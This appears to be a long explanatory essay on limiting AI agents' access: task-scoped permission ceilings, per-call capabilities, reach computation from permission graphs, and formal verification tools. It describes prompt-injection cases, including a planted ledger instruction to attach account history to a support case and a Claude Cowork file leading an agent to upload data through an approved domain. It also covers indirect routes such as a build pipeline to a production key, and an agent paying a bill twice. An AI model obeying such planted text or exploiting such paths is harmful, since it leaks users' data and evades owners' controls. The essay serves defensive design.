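Here $P_{\text{person}}$ is what the person who started the task may do, $P_{\text{service}}$ is what the agent service may do, and $P_{\text{owner}}$ is what the policies of the resource's owner and the organisation allow. An operation must belong to all four sets, and their intersection, $P_0$, is the task's ceiling. A junior employee therefore can't use the agent to open records that are closed to them. An executive who starts the same task doesn't give the agent executive access either, because the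 template leaves it out.

Next, an identity broker issues a credential that identifies the agent, the person and the task, and that expires no later than the task does. The credential works only with a cryptographic key that the harness holds and the model never receives. The harness uses the key to produce a proof for each request, so someone who copies the credential from a log can't use it without the key. Two existing web standards, OAuth Token Exchange and DPoP, provide most of this mechanism.

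DPoP's proof covers a request's web address and its method, such as reading or posting, but not contents like the recipient of a payment. Silverlock therefore adds a step in which software called an adapter writes out the complete request, including the operation, the resource, the recipient and any argument that affects its scope, and freezes it. The access engine checks the frozen version, and the adapter sends exactly that version, so that an agent cannot get approval for one payment and make another.

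The harness and the network both enforce the decision. The harness can distinguish a read from an update, but it checks only the calls that pass through it. The network can often check little more than a request's destination, but it also covers programs that the agent has started. If a bug in the harness lets a request through, the network's rules should still apply to it.

The last part of the design, the Trust Ratchet, takes permissions away as the task proceeds, so that

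$$P_0 \supseteq P_1 \supseteq P_2 \supseteq \dots$$

The policy lists in advance the events that trigger a reduction in permissions, such as reading protected data, and which permissions the task loses after each one. When such an event occurs, the harness withholds the data from the model until every enforcement point confirms that it has dropped the old permissions, cancelled outdated work, and closed or rechecked open connections. No one can restore a permission during the task, even by approving a request, so work that needs it must start as a new task in a fresh environment.

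A fixed perimeter can't limit an agent to the access each step of a task requires. If the agent has to contact an outside company early in the task and read confidential records later, the perimeter has to allow both the whole time.

### The reconciliation agent

Silverlock illustrates the model with a finance team's nightly job. The agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary to the team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor for certain exceptions. The ceiling lasts ten minutes and permits five operations:

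$$\begin{aligned} P_0 = \{ & (\text{processor report, collect}),\ (\text{ledger A, read}),\ (\text{ledger B, read}), \\ & (\text{processor support, open case}),\ (\text{finance channel, post summary}) \} \end{aligned}$$

The policy classes the report as protected. When it arrives, the harness holds it back until the enforcement points have removed both routes to the processor:

$$P_1 = \{ (\text{ledger A, read}),\ (\text{ledger B, read}),\ (\text{finance channel, post summary}) \}$$

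The model receives the report and reads the ledgers only after that. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, which the agent tries to follow. The harness blocks the attempt because opening a case was in $P_0$ but is not in $P_1$. If the agent tries to connect directly to the processor, the network blocks that too. A perimeter fixed at $P_0$ would have allowed the support case.

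The agent could also try to put the account history in its summary, so the design prevents it from writing free text to the channel. A trusted program checks that the result contains only a status and numerical totals, then stores it under an identifier. The posting tool accepts only that identifier. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak if an attacker controlled an approved destination, the summary's format were too broad or some route bypassed the checks.

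The example also has a drawback that the article doesn't discuss. The agent would find a mismatch between the report and the ledgers only after reading them, and by then it could no longer open a support case about it. A new task would have to open the case, and if that task received the protected data, it would start under the same restrictions unless an authorised step had first lowered the data's classification. A finance team may well accept this delay, but whoever writes the template has to plan the order of the work as well as the resources.

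### A capability for each call

AgentCap, a research system from Virginia Tech that its developers have tested, grants authority in smaller units. Its policy engine issues a signed capability for each tool call the model proposes, and a separate gateway verifies the capability before forwarding the call (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, *AGENTCAP*, 2026). In the paper's sample banking policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

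The engine issues a capability only if the request passes seven checks. The tool must be in the policy's catalogue, and the model must declare a purpose that the policy allows for that tool. The agent must not be suspended, and its trust score, which falls after each refused or abnormal call, must be high enough. The agent must already hold any prerequisite capabilities, such as the one for checking the account balance, and the new capability must not form a forbidden combination with those it holds. Finally, a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, must have support in a trusted source, such as the user's request. The engine refuses the request if the argument appears only in untrusted text the agent has read.

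This last check provides much of the link between an action and the task. Each policy covers a whole field, such as banking, and the model chooses which purpose to declare. A misled model could therefore declare an acceptable purpose, but it can't as easily make an attacker's account number appear in the user's request.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions, AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

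| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Loss in completion of tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are large reductions for a modest loss of useful work, and each check takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. But each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers wrote the policies by hand, using the benchmarks' own descriptions of the tools and user tasks. They froze the AgentDojo policies before the tests and included no rules that matched particular attacks, but they knew what the users would ask for. A company whose staff make less predictable requests could see more legitimate calls refused.

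Some of the remaining attacks were only meant to make the model write a certain reply, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The others used an argument or a text source that the policy had failed to mark as sensitive or untrusted. Policy errors can also block legitimate work. A tool that searches the policies for mistakes found two contradictory rules in a customer-service policy that prevented any agent from getting permission to delete a customer.

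### Judging each action or leaving less to judge

Google also wants to authorise individual actions, but its approach relies more on judgement when each action is requested. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes adding an AI system, called the reasoning engine, to fixed rules. The engine considers the person's job and current assignments, their recent behaviour, the sensitivity of the data and what the agent is trying to do. It then allows the action, denies it or issues a challenge, which might require the person to explain the request, touch a security key or get a manager's approval.

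In Valente and Zalewski's example, an agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports, tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. Google's older system, BeyondCorp, lets the request through because the agent and the person using it both have valid identities on an authorised machine. The new engine takes into account that this person works only on certain regional accounts and that the document's usual readers are the strategy and finance teams. A policy also requires a relevant work assignment for data this sensitive. The person therefore has to confirm that they intended the request and get approval from the team that owns the data. If they fail these checks and a slower investigation finds signs of data theft, the system cuts off their access.

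Silverlock objects to relying on inferred intent because an attacker can influence the inference through the same text that misleads the agent. Cloudflare's alternative is to shrink the set of permitted actions so there is less to judge. If SalesGenie's template covered only sales reports, the access engine would deny access to the strategy document without inferring intent.

A template handles legitimate but unexpected actions less well. An employee who has just joined a strategy project could pass Google's challenges and carry on, whereas under Cloudflare's model someone would have to authorise a new task. Silverlock says the two designs fit together, and that seems right if the reasoning engine can only refuse or question actions that the task's permissions already allow. An error by the engine could then let the agent do something inappropriate, but never something outside those permissions.

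There is little public evidence on which approach works better in practice. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), the July announcement of Google's model, reports that early internal deployments have improved the detection of access abuse, but gives no figures.

### Who writes the templates

Someone has to decide what access each task needs. Silverlock argues that this work grows with the number of different tasks, not the number of runs, so one template can serve a nightly reconciliation job for years. Logs of past runs can also help identify corrections. This is a good answer for routine jobs, but it helps much less with a general assistant that gets a new kind of request every hour.

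A model could write the limits instead, but the results so far are mixed. Noyan's small classifier withheld a necessary permission from 21% of test tasks and granted an unnecessary one to 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a necessary permission from only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one to 42%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a necessary permission, and on average at least 90% of the permissions granted should be needed. No version met both conditions. An attacker who can alter a task's description can also trick the classifier into granting unnecessary permissions.

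Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which the model generates the policy as it works. On AgentDojo tasks without attacks, GPT-4o completed 68% with Progent and 78% with AgentCap's handwritten policies. The generated rules often allowed only the values that the model had expected and blocked legitimate calls that used others. AgentCap's developers ran this comparison themselves, but its results agree with Noyan's. Careful human work still seems to produce better limits, so organisations that want narrow limits will have to pay for that work.

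### Rules that are too coarse

A rule can treat two actions differently only if the permissions distinguish between them. Noyan tested three rules that block dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading an uploaded file and making a web request. Without the classifier, the rules applied to everything a department was allowed to do, and they blocked 6% of the engineering department's legitimate tasks, 22% of the security department's and 31% of the data team's. The data team's 28 blocked tasks all needed web requests but no uploaded file, and the rules blocked them because the team's permissions included both.

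This result supports checking each action when the agent attempts it. Of the 57 tasks blocked across the three departments, 56 would never have used both halves of the forbidden pair, so a rule that acted only when an agent attempted the second half should have let those 56 through. Noyan did not test that version. Such a rule also wouldn't help if a single permission covered both safe and dangerous uses. The permission to read a database was the largest source of excess risk in the study, and it applied equally to harmless tables and confidential ones. Silverlock likewise expects broad Trust Ratchet policies to deny some harmless work, and treats these denials as evidence for improving the next template, which comes too late for the tasks already denied.

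The invoice agent faces the same difficulty. If its template had one operation for paying an approved invoice and another for accepting a contract, the access engine could allow the payment and refuse the contract. If both went through a general operation called "pay vendor", the renewal might pass every check. Duplicate payments can also get through. In an early trial by Hagverdiyev, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice without leaving its permitted scope, and none of AgentCap's seven checks counts earlier payments. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and the payment system is a better place than the agent's harness to check whether the company has already paid an invoice.

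### One agent, several people

The formula for the ceiling assumes that one person started the task. But many companies want an agent to answer everyone in a shared channel, and Silverlock says Cloudflare is not comfortable claiming that anyone can yet build complete access control for this. Suppose Alice may see revenue data but Bob may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open, and Bob then asks about it. A full answer gives Bob data he shouldn't have. If the agent uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Saved answers cause the same problem, because the agent may give Bob a reply it prepared with Alice's access.

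Leaving the decision to the model is unreliable. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 models controlled access to sensitive information when simulated colleagues asked for it, some of whom tried to trick the models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the information but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GLM-5.3, a model with publicly available weights, had the best balance, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness, but even that privacy score is a weak guarantee for a salary database.

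Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes a product that works in shared channels under its own accounts, which avoids the choice between Alice's permissions and Bob's. An administrator sets its access for each channel, so a member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow it. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary for agents that work with whole teams. Administrators can prevent it by limiting each channel to what its least privileged member may see, but that brings back the common grant.

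Anthropic plans an option that would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requesting person's own permissions allow it. This would stop Bob from sending the agent to a source he can't open, but would not by itself deal with material Claude had already read for Alice that was still in the conversation. Silverlock suggests labelling each item with the permissions under which the agent obtained it and comparing that label with the asker's permissions, but knows of no widely deployed system that does this from start to finish. For now, under Cloudflare's model, a shared agent can either keep each person's work separate or use only the access that everyone has in common.

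## The case for computing reach from the permissions

A manifest or task template lists what an agent may do directly, but the effects of those actions can depend on systems that aren't on the list. For example, the parser manifest let the agent push to one branch but didn't specify whether a test pipeline would run what it pushed. Some researchers argue that an auditor should never have to guess about this. If an organisation records which programs hold which permissions, and which programs act on the output of others, software can calculate everything the agent could reach. Two auditors with the same records would get the same answer, and either could repeat the calculation after a change.

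In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) noted that many supposedly secure systems had been broken within hours, and that few had come with a proof of security. They explained that individual protection rules look simple but can interact in extremely complex ways, so an informal argument often misses a combination that an attacker can use. An AI agent that looks for a way around every obstacle may find such a combination even when nobody is attacking the system.

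### The access matrix and the safety question

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) introduced the access matrix, a standard way to write down permissions. The matrix has a row for each domain (a context with its own powers, such as a user account or a running program) and a column for each object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. Most cells are empty, so real systems store the matrix in pieces. A row stored with its domain is called a capability list, and a column stored with its object is called an access control list.

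The matrix also changes over time. Under Lampson's rules, the owner of a file can give anyone access to it, and a domain can pass on a permission it holds if that permission has a copy flag. An auditor who reads the matrix today knows what each program may do now, but not what it might be able to do after a few such transfers.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) turned this worry into a precise question. In its model, a system has a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects (active entities such as running programs) and objects. For example, a command for sharing a file would check that the sharer has the right "own" and then enter "read" in a friend's cell.

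The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current matrix, could enter a given right in a cell that didn't have it before. If no sequence can, the matrix is safe for that right. Owners share files on purpose, so Harrison and colleagues advise deleting the trusted subjects from the matrix first. For an agent, that would mean removing the administrators and asking what the agent could obtain without their help.

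### Why no method works for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system their model can describe. Their proof uses the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and can carry out any computation. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter a chosen final state.

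The proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject holds over itself. One more right marks the machine's current cell and state. Each step of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and replaces them, and if the machine runs out of tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine enters that state. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine ever enters its final state, which no algorithm can do.

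A real computer can't create subjects without limit, and if nothing new can appear, the question does have an answer. But Harrison and colleagues showed that finding it may still take an impractical amount of time. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. Such systems are too limited to be useful, since no single command could create a file and also record its owner. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the paper, including one in a proof about these one-operation systems.)

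The result still allows a proof that one particular system is safe, but it means that designers of permission systems have to keep the rules simple enough to analyse. An organisation that lets every team invent its own rules for granting and delegating access may end up with a system whose consequences nobody can calculate.

### Four rules that a computer can analyse

Jones and colleagues presented a system, the take-grant model, in which calculating reach is fast. It represents permissions as a graph, with an arrow from each subject to everything it has rights over. Only four rules can change the graph. A subject with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can give the other any of its own rights. A subject can also create something new with any rights over it, or give up rights it already has.

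Bishop explains in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* why these rules are easy to analyse. If two subjects cooperate, rights can pass in either direction along a take or grant arrow between them. Every subject in a connected group can therefore obtain any right that another member has. To find out whether an agent could ever obtain a key, a program looks for a holder of the key and then for a suitable path from that holder to the agent. This search takes time proportional to the size of the permission graph, even if subjects can create any number of new objects.

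The model is a worst-case one, because a right counts as obtainable if a subject can get it when everyone on the path helps. Bishop also covers theft, where a subject obtains a right without any of its original holders giving it away. A program can check for theft just as quickly.

Data can also leak without any transfer of rights. Suppose a program can read a confidential file and write to a shared folder. Anyone who reads the folder may learn what the file contains without having permission to open it. Bishop adds separate rules for such information flows and argues that these flows often matter more than the transfer of rights, since many security policies are meant to prevent leaks.

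### An agent, a repository and a production key

Suppose a coding agent may write to a repository and do nothing else. A build service runs whatever code the repository contains, and it holds a production key that lets its holder change the servers customers use. The access matrix looks like this.

| | Repository | Production key | Production servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | write | | |
| Build service | read and run | use | |
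| Anyone who uses the key | | | change |

The agent's cell under "Production key" is empty, and no rule in this system can ever add a right to it, so the matrix is safe in Harrison and colleagues' sense. But the agent can write a program that uses the key, and the build service will run it.

To include such effects, the calculation needs rules about what systems do with each other's output:

1. If the agent can write something that a service runs, it can control that service.
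2. If the agent can control a service, it can use every key that the service holds.
3. If the agent can use a key, it can do whatever the key permits.

Let $G$ be the agent's direct grants, and let $F(X)$ be $G$ together with everything that one application of a rule adds to a set $X$. The agent's reach is the smallest set that contains $G$ and to which the rules add nothing new:

$$\text{Reach} = F(\varnothing) \cup F(F(\varnothing)) \cup F(F(F(\varnothing))) \cup \dots$$

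An agent's reach is the smallest set of operations that includes its direct grant and satisfies the rules. It has to be the smallest because the set of all possible operations also satisfies the rules, whatever the agent's permissions are. The calculation starts with the direct grant and applies the rules repeatedly until a round adds no new operations.

| Round | What it adds to the agent's reach | Reason |
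|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write to the repository | Direct grant |
| 2 | Control the build service | It runs what the repository contains |
| 3 | Use the production key | The build service holds it |
| 4 | Change the production servers | The key permits it |
| 5 | Nothing | |

The calculation always ends, because the example has a fixed number of resources and operations and the rules never remove anything from the set.

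Now suppose the company takes the production key away from the build service. Round 3 then adds nothing, and the agent's reach is limited to writing to the repository and controlling the build service. The agent's own grants haven't changed, so an auditor who looked only at those would see no difference between an agent that can change the live servers and one that can't.

Something still has to install new software on the servers, so the company might move the key to a deployment service. If that service automatically installs and runs whatever the build service produces, the agent controls it too, and the production servers are back within reach two rounds later. The company would have to close the path somewhere else, for example by requiring a person to review each release. Recalculating the agent's reach shows whether a change has closed the path or only made it longer, which is hard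 to see by inspection in a system with hundreds of services.

The company needs accurate records to compute an agent's reach from the permissions. The repository's settings show who may write to it, the pipeline's definition shows what the build service runs, and a separate store holds the keys. A different team may look after each of these, and the path from the repository to the keys is visible only when someone combines them.

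### Authority and the confused deputy

The agent in this example has permission to do one thing but authority to do four. Operating-system researchers had noticed the difference by the 1970s. Harrison and colleagues describe a command for indirect reading, which they count as a leak. It lets one subject read a file through another subject that has access. The command enters the right to read in the access matrix and immediately deletes it, so the matrix is the same before and after, although the data has moved.

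Norm Hardy described a related problem in a short 1988 article called *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics in a system folder that also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler which file to use for its debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, and the billing records were lost.

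The compiler was a deputy because it acted for the user while holding permissions of its own. It was confused because it had only a filename, which could not indicate whether it was using the user's permission or its own. If the system had used capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records could not have supplied one for them.

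Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, describes how to build whole systems on this idea. In an object-capability system, a program starts with no ambient authority and can act only on objects to which it holds a reference. It can hold a reference from the start, get one by creating a new object, receive one from its own creator, or receive one from another program that already has it. No program can gain access to an object by guessing its name. The connections that exist at the start therefore limit those that can exist later, and an auditor can calculate that limit from the graph.

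Miller also distinguishes between a limit based on the graph alone and a tighter one that accounts for what the programs in between do. If a service only counts the lines in the repository, the agent can't make it misuse a key, even though the service reads the agent's files. This distinction is less helpful when the service is also an AI agent, because text in the repository might redirect it. A cautious auditor would therefore treat anything an agent reads as something it might carry out.

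Capabilities solve only part of the confused deputy problem for agents. They prevent an outsider from naming a file and having the agent open it with someone else's permission. But if an agent holds one capability to read customer records and another to send email, a planted instruction may lead it to email those records out. The calculation of reach therefore has to include every capability the agent holds, whatever the user intended it for.

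### Policies as logical formulas

Real permissions can depend on conditions that a single word in a table leaves out. A company may allow access only from certain networks, to files with certain labels, or to people on a certain team, and these conditions can interact. Anyone calculating what follows from an agent's direct grants first needs to work out what those grants are under these conditions.

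Amazon's Zelkova, which John Backes and colleagues described in 2018, answers such questions for the policies that control access to Amazon's cloud. It translates a policy into a logical formula and gives it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values could make a formula true. Amazon designed Cedar, a newer policy language, to support this kind of analysis. A Cedar policy consists of rules that permit or forbid requests, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it.

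Suppose a company writes one rule for its coding agent.

```
permit (principal == Agent::"fixer",
        action == Action::"push",
        resource)
when { resource.repository == "parser" };
```

The company wants to be sure that the agent can't push to a protected branch. The solver therefore looks for a request that the policy permits and the company doesn't want:

$$\text{agent} = \text{fixer} \ \wedge\ \text{action} = \text{push} \ \wedge\ \text{repository} = \text{parser} \ \wedge\ \text{protected} = \text{true}$$

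The formula contains no contradiction, so the solver returns an example, such as a push to the parser project's main branch. The company then adds a rule that forbids pushes to protected branches. This adds the condition $\text{protected} = \text{false}$ to every permitted push, which makes the formula contradictory, so the solver reports that no such request exists. This answer covers every request that the policy's vocabulary can express, whereas a test suite covers only the requests that someone thought to try.

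*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) uses the same method to compare whole policies. The solver can check whether every request that one policy permits is also permitted by another. In the paper's system, a language model drafts a policy, a person or another model approves small statements of what the policy should do, and the solver checks the draft against those statements. The final policy permitted exactly the same requests as an independently prepared one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the model wrote the policy unaided.

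Vatsa and colleagues give an example of how a policy can pass every check and still be wrong. A musician wants the members of her band to be able to download an unreleased album. If the policy's vocabulary describes people only by their role, such as "band member", the policy lets members of any band download it. They warn that no later check can catch this, because every check uses the same vocabulary. Somebody has to notice the problem when reviewing the vocabulary.

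Cedar's analysis also covers one authorisation decision at a time. It can establish that the agent may push to the repository, but not that a build service will run what it pushes. A full calculation of reach would use the solver to find the direct grants and then apply rules like those in the previous example.

### What recent work on agents proves

Three projects published between May and November 2026 apply these methods to AI agents. Each proves something about a simplified description of the agent and relies on other means to connect that description to the real system.

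*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) covers skills, the add-on packages of instructions and scripts that some agents can install. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting the network. If $D$ is the declared set and $\Pi(\tau)$ is the set of capabilities that appear in a run $\tau$, the goal is to prove that $\Pi(\tau) \subseteq D$ for every run. This is similar to the perimeter claim at the start, but for one add-on.

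Metere combines three checks. An analyser reads the skill's scripts without running them and lists every effect they could have, erring on the side of listing too many. The software that carries out the model's tool calls blocks any call outside $D$. Finally, an exhaustive search checks whether any short sequence of calls would change something without a matching approval in the log.

The paper gives only proof sketches for its theorems, and one sketch has a gap. Metere's definition of a run includes requests that the software refuses. Nothing can stop a model from requesting an undeclared capability, so the argument establishes only that undeclared capabilities are never used. The released analyser is also weaker than the theorem assumes, because it searches the scripts for known patterns and could miss an effect that no pattern matches. Even with a complete proof, the model could still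 reveal confidential data in an ordinary reply, which requires no capability.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, check the flow of data while the agent works. A language model reads the task and extracts the files, tools, destinations and conditions involved. Ordinary software turns these into a graph, and labels such as "secret" spread along its arrows from each step to the steps that use its output. Before each action that has an effect, a solver checks rules such as this one, which says that no step may both carry secret data and have permission to send data over the network:

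$$\forall v:\ \neg\,(\text{secret}(v) \wedge \text{may send}(v))$$

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for a given graph, the solver never approves a flow that the policy forbids. They state three assumptions: every relevant action passes through their gateway, the software that carries out an action does no more than the solver allowed, and the translation of the policy is correct. They do not claim that the language model extracts the right graph. In one case, the model missed a project's rules about tests, and the solver approved an action that those rules should have blocked.

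FAVA stopped 631 of 638 violations in the researchers' tests, but it also blocked 69 of 163 legitimate cases. In the two collections of tasks written in ordinary language, it allowed only 3 of 72 legitimate tasks. It gave the right answer in 500 of the 576 cases in those collections, while blocking everything would have been right in 504. It made no errors on the other two collections, but the larger of these supplied labelled evidence about what had happened in each run. The solver takes about a millisecond per check, so the hard part is getting an accurate graph from a written request.

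*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and academic researchers, avoids that step by observing what commands do. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds any network request at a proxy. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and translates them into 11 basic actions such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

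Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then tries to upload it again. Both uploads use the same command, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the "sensitive" label moved to the report with the copied data. A fixed list of allowed destinations would either allow both uploads or block both.

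Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and proved seven properties of it for action sequences of any length. For example, an agent that starts without secret data never receives any, and no data ever goes to a site on the blocked list. The proofs cover the 11 basic actions but not the translation from system calls to those actions, so the researchers tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an AI agent that tried to get past it. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they repaired gaps in the tracing.

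On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and interfered with 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode caught 315 of the same attacks and interfered with 155 harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because the researchers included only runs in which Tether could model every action and refined its policy using runs from the benchmarks. They excluded runs with background processes or database queries, for example, although Tether can block those operations entirely. The seven proofs don't depend on the benchmarks, but they apply only to this policy, so a company with a different policy would need its own proofs.

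### Tools without a bounded interface

Critics can object that the calculation works only if each tool has a known set of effects. An invoice lookup tool does, but a shell accepts any command, and a code interpreter runs any program. Even a complete record of such a tool's inputs would not show what it can do.

*Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces* (Pelov, 2026), an Internet-Draft, or working paper for the body that develops internet standards, offers some vocabulary for this problem. It calls a tool bounded if a published description covers its inputs, outputs and errors completely enough for software to check any call without interpreting it. A dynamic tool, such as one that answers questions in ordinary language, needs a person or a model to interpret its calls.

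Pelov argues that many of the tools agents use could be bounded, but that MCP gives nobody a way to rely on this. A tool's developer can't declare that its description is complete, and no outside party confirms that the tool behaves as described. The description may change during a session, and nothing links the approved version to the one in use. Errors come back as free text, so software can't reliably determine whether a failed call changed anything. The draft proposes no solution, although Pelov reports having built a prototype with existing components.

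For an auditor, the most serious of these gaps is that tool descriptions can change. Reach calculated from yesterday's descriptions may be wrong today, so the organisation would need to freeze each description and recalculate reach whenever one changes.

Better descriptions would not solve the problem of the shell. Its input is a line of text, which is easy to describe exactly, but Pelov notes that a bounded interface does not limit a tool's side effects. Sistla and colleagues explain that even a short command may start a script whose file and network operations are hard to predict from its text. Metere's analyser therefore assumes that a script could have any effect if it builds and runs new code or starts an unanalysed program, and a skill containing such a script can't receive the highest rating. Zhang and colleagues treat the whole shell as a single, coarse destination for data.

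The best reply is that the layer below must limit such a tool. If a sandbox allows the set of operations $S$, the auditor can assume that an agent with a shell may do everything in $S$:

$$\text{run commands} \in \text{Reach} \ \Rightarrow\ S \subseteq \text{Reach}$$

The rest of the calculation then proceeds as before. For the parser task, the calculation would start from the manifest's files, sites and credentials, and nobody would have to predict any commands. If the sandbox works, it limits the shell's effects, even though the shell itself remains unbounded.

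This answer is sound but coarse. If the sandbox allows the agent to read a confidential file and to contact an outside site, the auditor must assume the file may end up there. Tether can be more precise because it observes each command, but it still has to make cautious assumptions. For example, when an agent searched a whole disk for a word, the search opened some secret files. Tether treated the agent as having read them and blocked the agent's later actions, which accounted for some of the 74 harmless runs that Tether disrupted.

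### What the models leave out

A proof about a model covers only what the model includes, so Bishop distinguishes a safe model from a secure system. A model is safe if no sequence of its rules leads to a forbidden result. A system is secure only if its model is safe and the software implements that model correctly. Bishop adds that people prove safety far more often than security, because showing that a complex implementation is correct is much harder.

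Mistakes in the implementation are common even in security products. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes several commercial gateways that had correct policies but let in requests they should have refused, in some cases because two parts of the same product interpreted a web address differently. Iammongkol and colleagues generate the code that enforces a policy directly from a specification, and prove that it accepts exactly the requests the policy allows. They had to restrict the policy language to do this, and they state that the proof does not show that the policy itself is secure. Cedar's developers instead rely on testing to check their implementation, comparing the working software's answers with those of a model in Lean.

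A model can also leave out a whole part of the system. As described, none of the three agent projects would find the path from the repository to the production key. Tether treats pushing code as an upload to a network site, and none of its 11 actions represents a build service on another machine that later runs the code. FAVA's guarantee covers only actions that pass through its gateway, and the build service's actions would not. A skill that declares network access could push the code and still satisfy Metere's definition. The simple calculation finds the path only because someone included the fact that the build service runs the repository's code.

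## The case that limits on resources are not enough

Critics of resource limits argue that an agent can do serious harm even if every control described so far works and the agent stays within its perimeter, because a list of permitted resources and operations doesn't restrict how the agent combines them. For instance, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email has all the access it needs to leak those records.

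### Data that left through an approved domain

In May 2026, Anthropic described a case of this kind in Claude Cowork. An outside party had reported that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could lead the agent to send other files from that folder to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Cowork can't function without contacting that service, so the list of approved destinations included it. The network filter found the destination on the list and let the traffic through, so the data left even though the sandbox worked as designed.

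The filter enforced its rule correctly, but the rule granted more than its authors had in mind. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants every function the agent can reach there. If $F(d)$ is the set of functions that the service at domain $d$ offers, then

$$\text{approve}(d) \ \Rightarrow\ \{(d, f) : f \in F(d)\} \subseteq P.$$

Here $F(d)$ included the model queries that Cowork needed, but also uploading files to other people's accounts. It can also grow whenever the service adds a feature, even if the list stays the same. The parser manifest has the same weakness. It approved a package site with the comment "downloads only", but a filter that checks only domain names couldn't enforce that.

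Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that passes a request to its service only if the request carries the session's own credential. The proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because the service can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Such a theft is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic warns that when planted text misleads an agent in this way, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

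### Three tools that are harmless apart

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has three things: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Instructions planted in the text an agent reads work because the model receives that text and its user's request as one sequence, and can't reliably tell them apart.

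Suppose a company gives its sales agent three tools.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted text | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ledger, read only | Yes | No | No |
| Public product reviews, read only | No | Yes | No |
| Email to any address | No | No | Yes |

A reviewer who considers one tool at a time could reasonably approve all three. The ledger tool can't send anything, the reviews are already public, and the email tool has no access to secrets. Even a reviewer who considers them in pairs would find that each pair lacks something the attack needs. The danger appears only for the whole set $S$:

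$$\text{exposed}(S) = \text{private}(S) \wedge \text{untrusted}(S) \wedge \text{outward}(S),$$

where a set has a property if any tool in it does. A harmless tool can therefore make an existing set dangerous, so the company has to review the whole set again whenever someone adds one.

In practice, a single tool often has more than one of these properties. An inbox contains private messages, and anyone can send instructions to it. Willison describes a tool server for code repositories that had all three properties, because it could read public issue reports, read private projects and publish changes. Outward channels are also easy to miss, since even loading an image from a website can send data out. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outward channel, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several vendors.

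Willison has little faith in filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate that would be unacceptable in web security. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely. That advice is sound, but following it means giving up useful tools such as an assistant that reads and answers email, which has all three properties by design.

### Who gave permission and where the text came from

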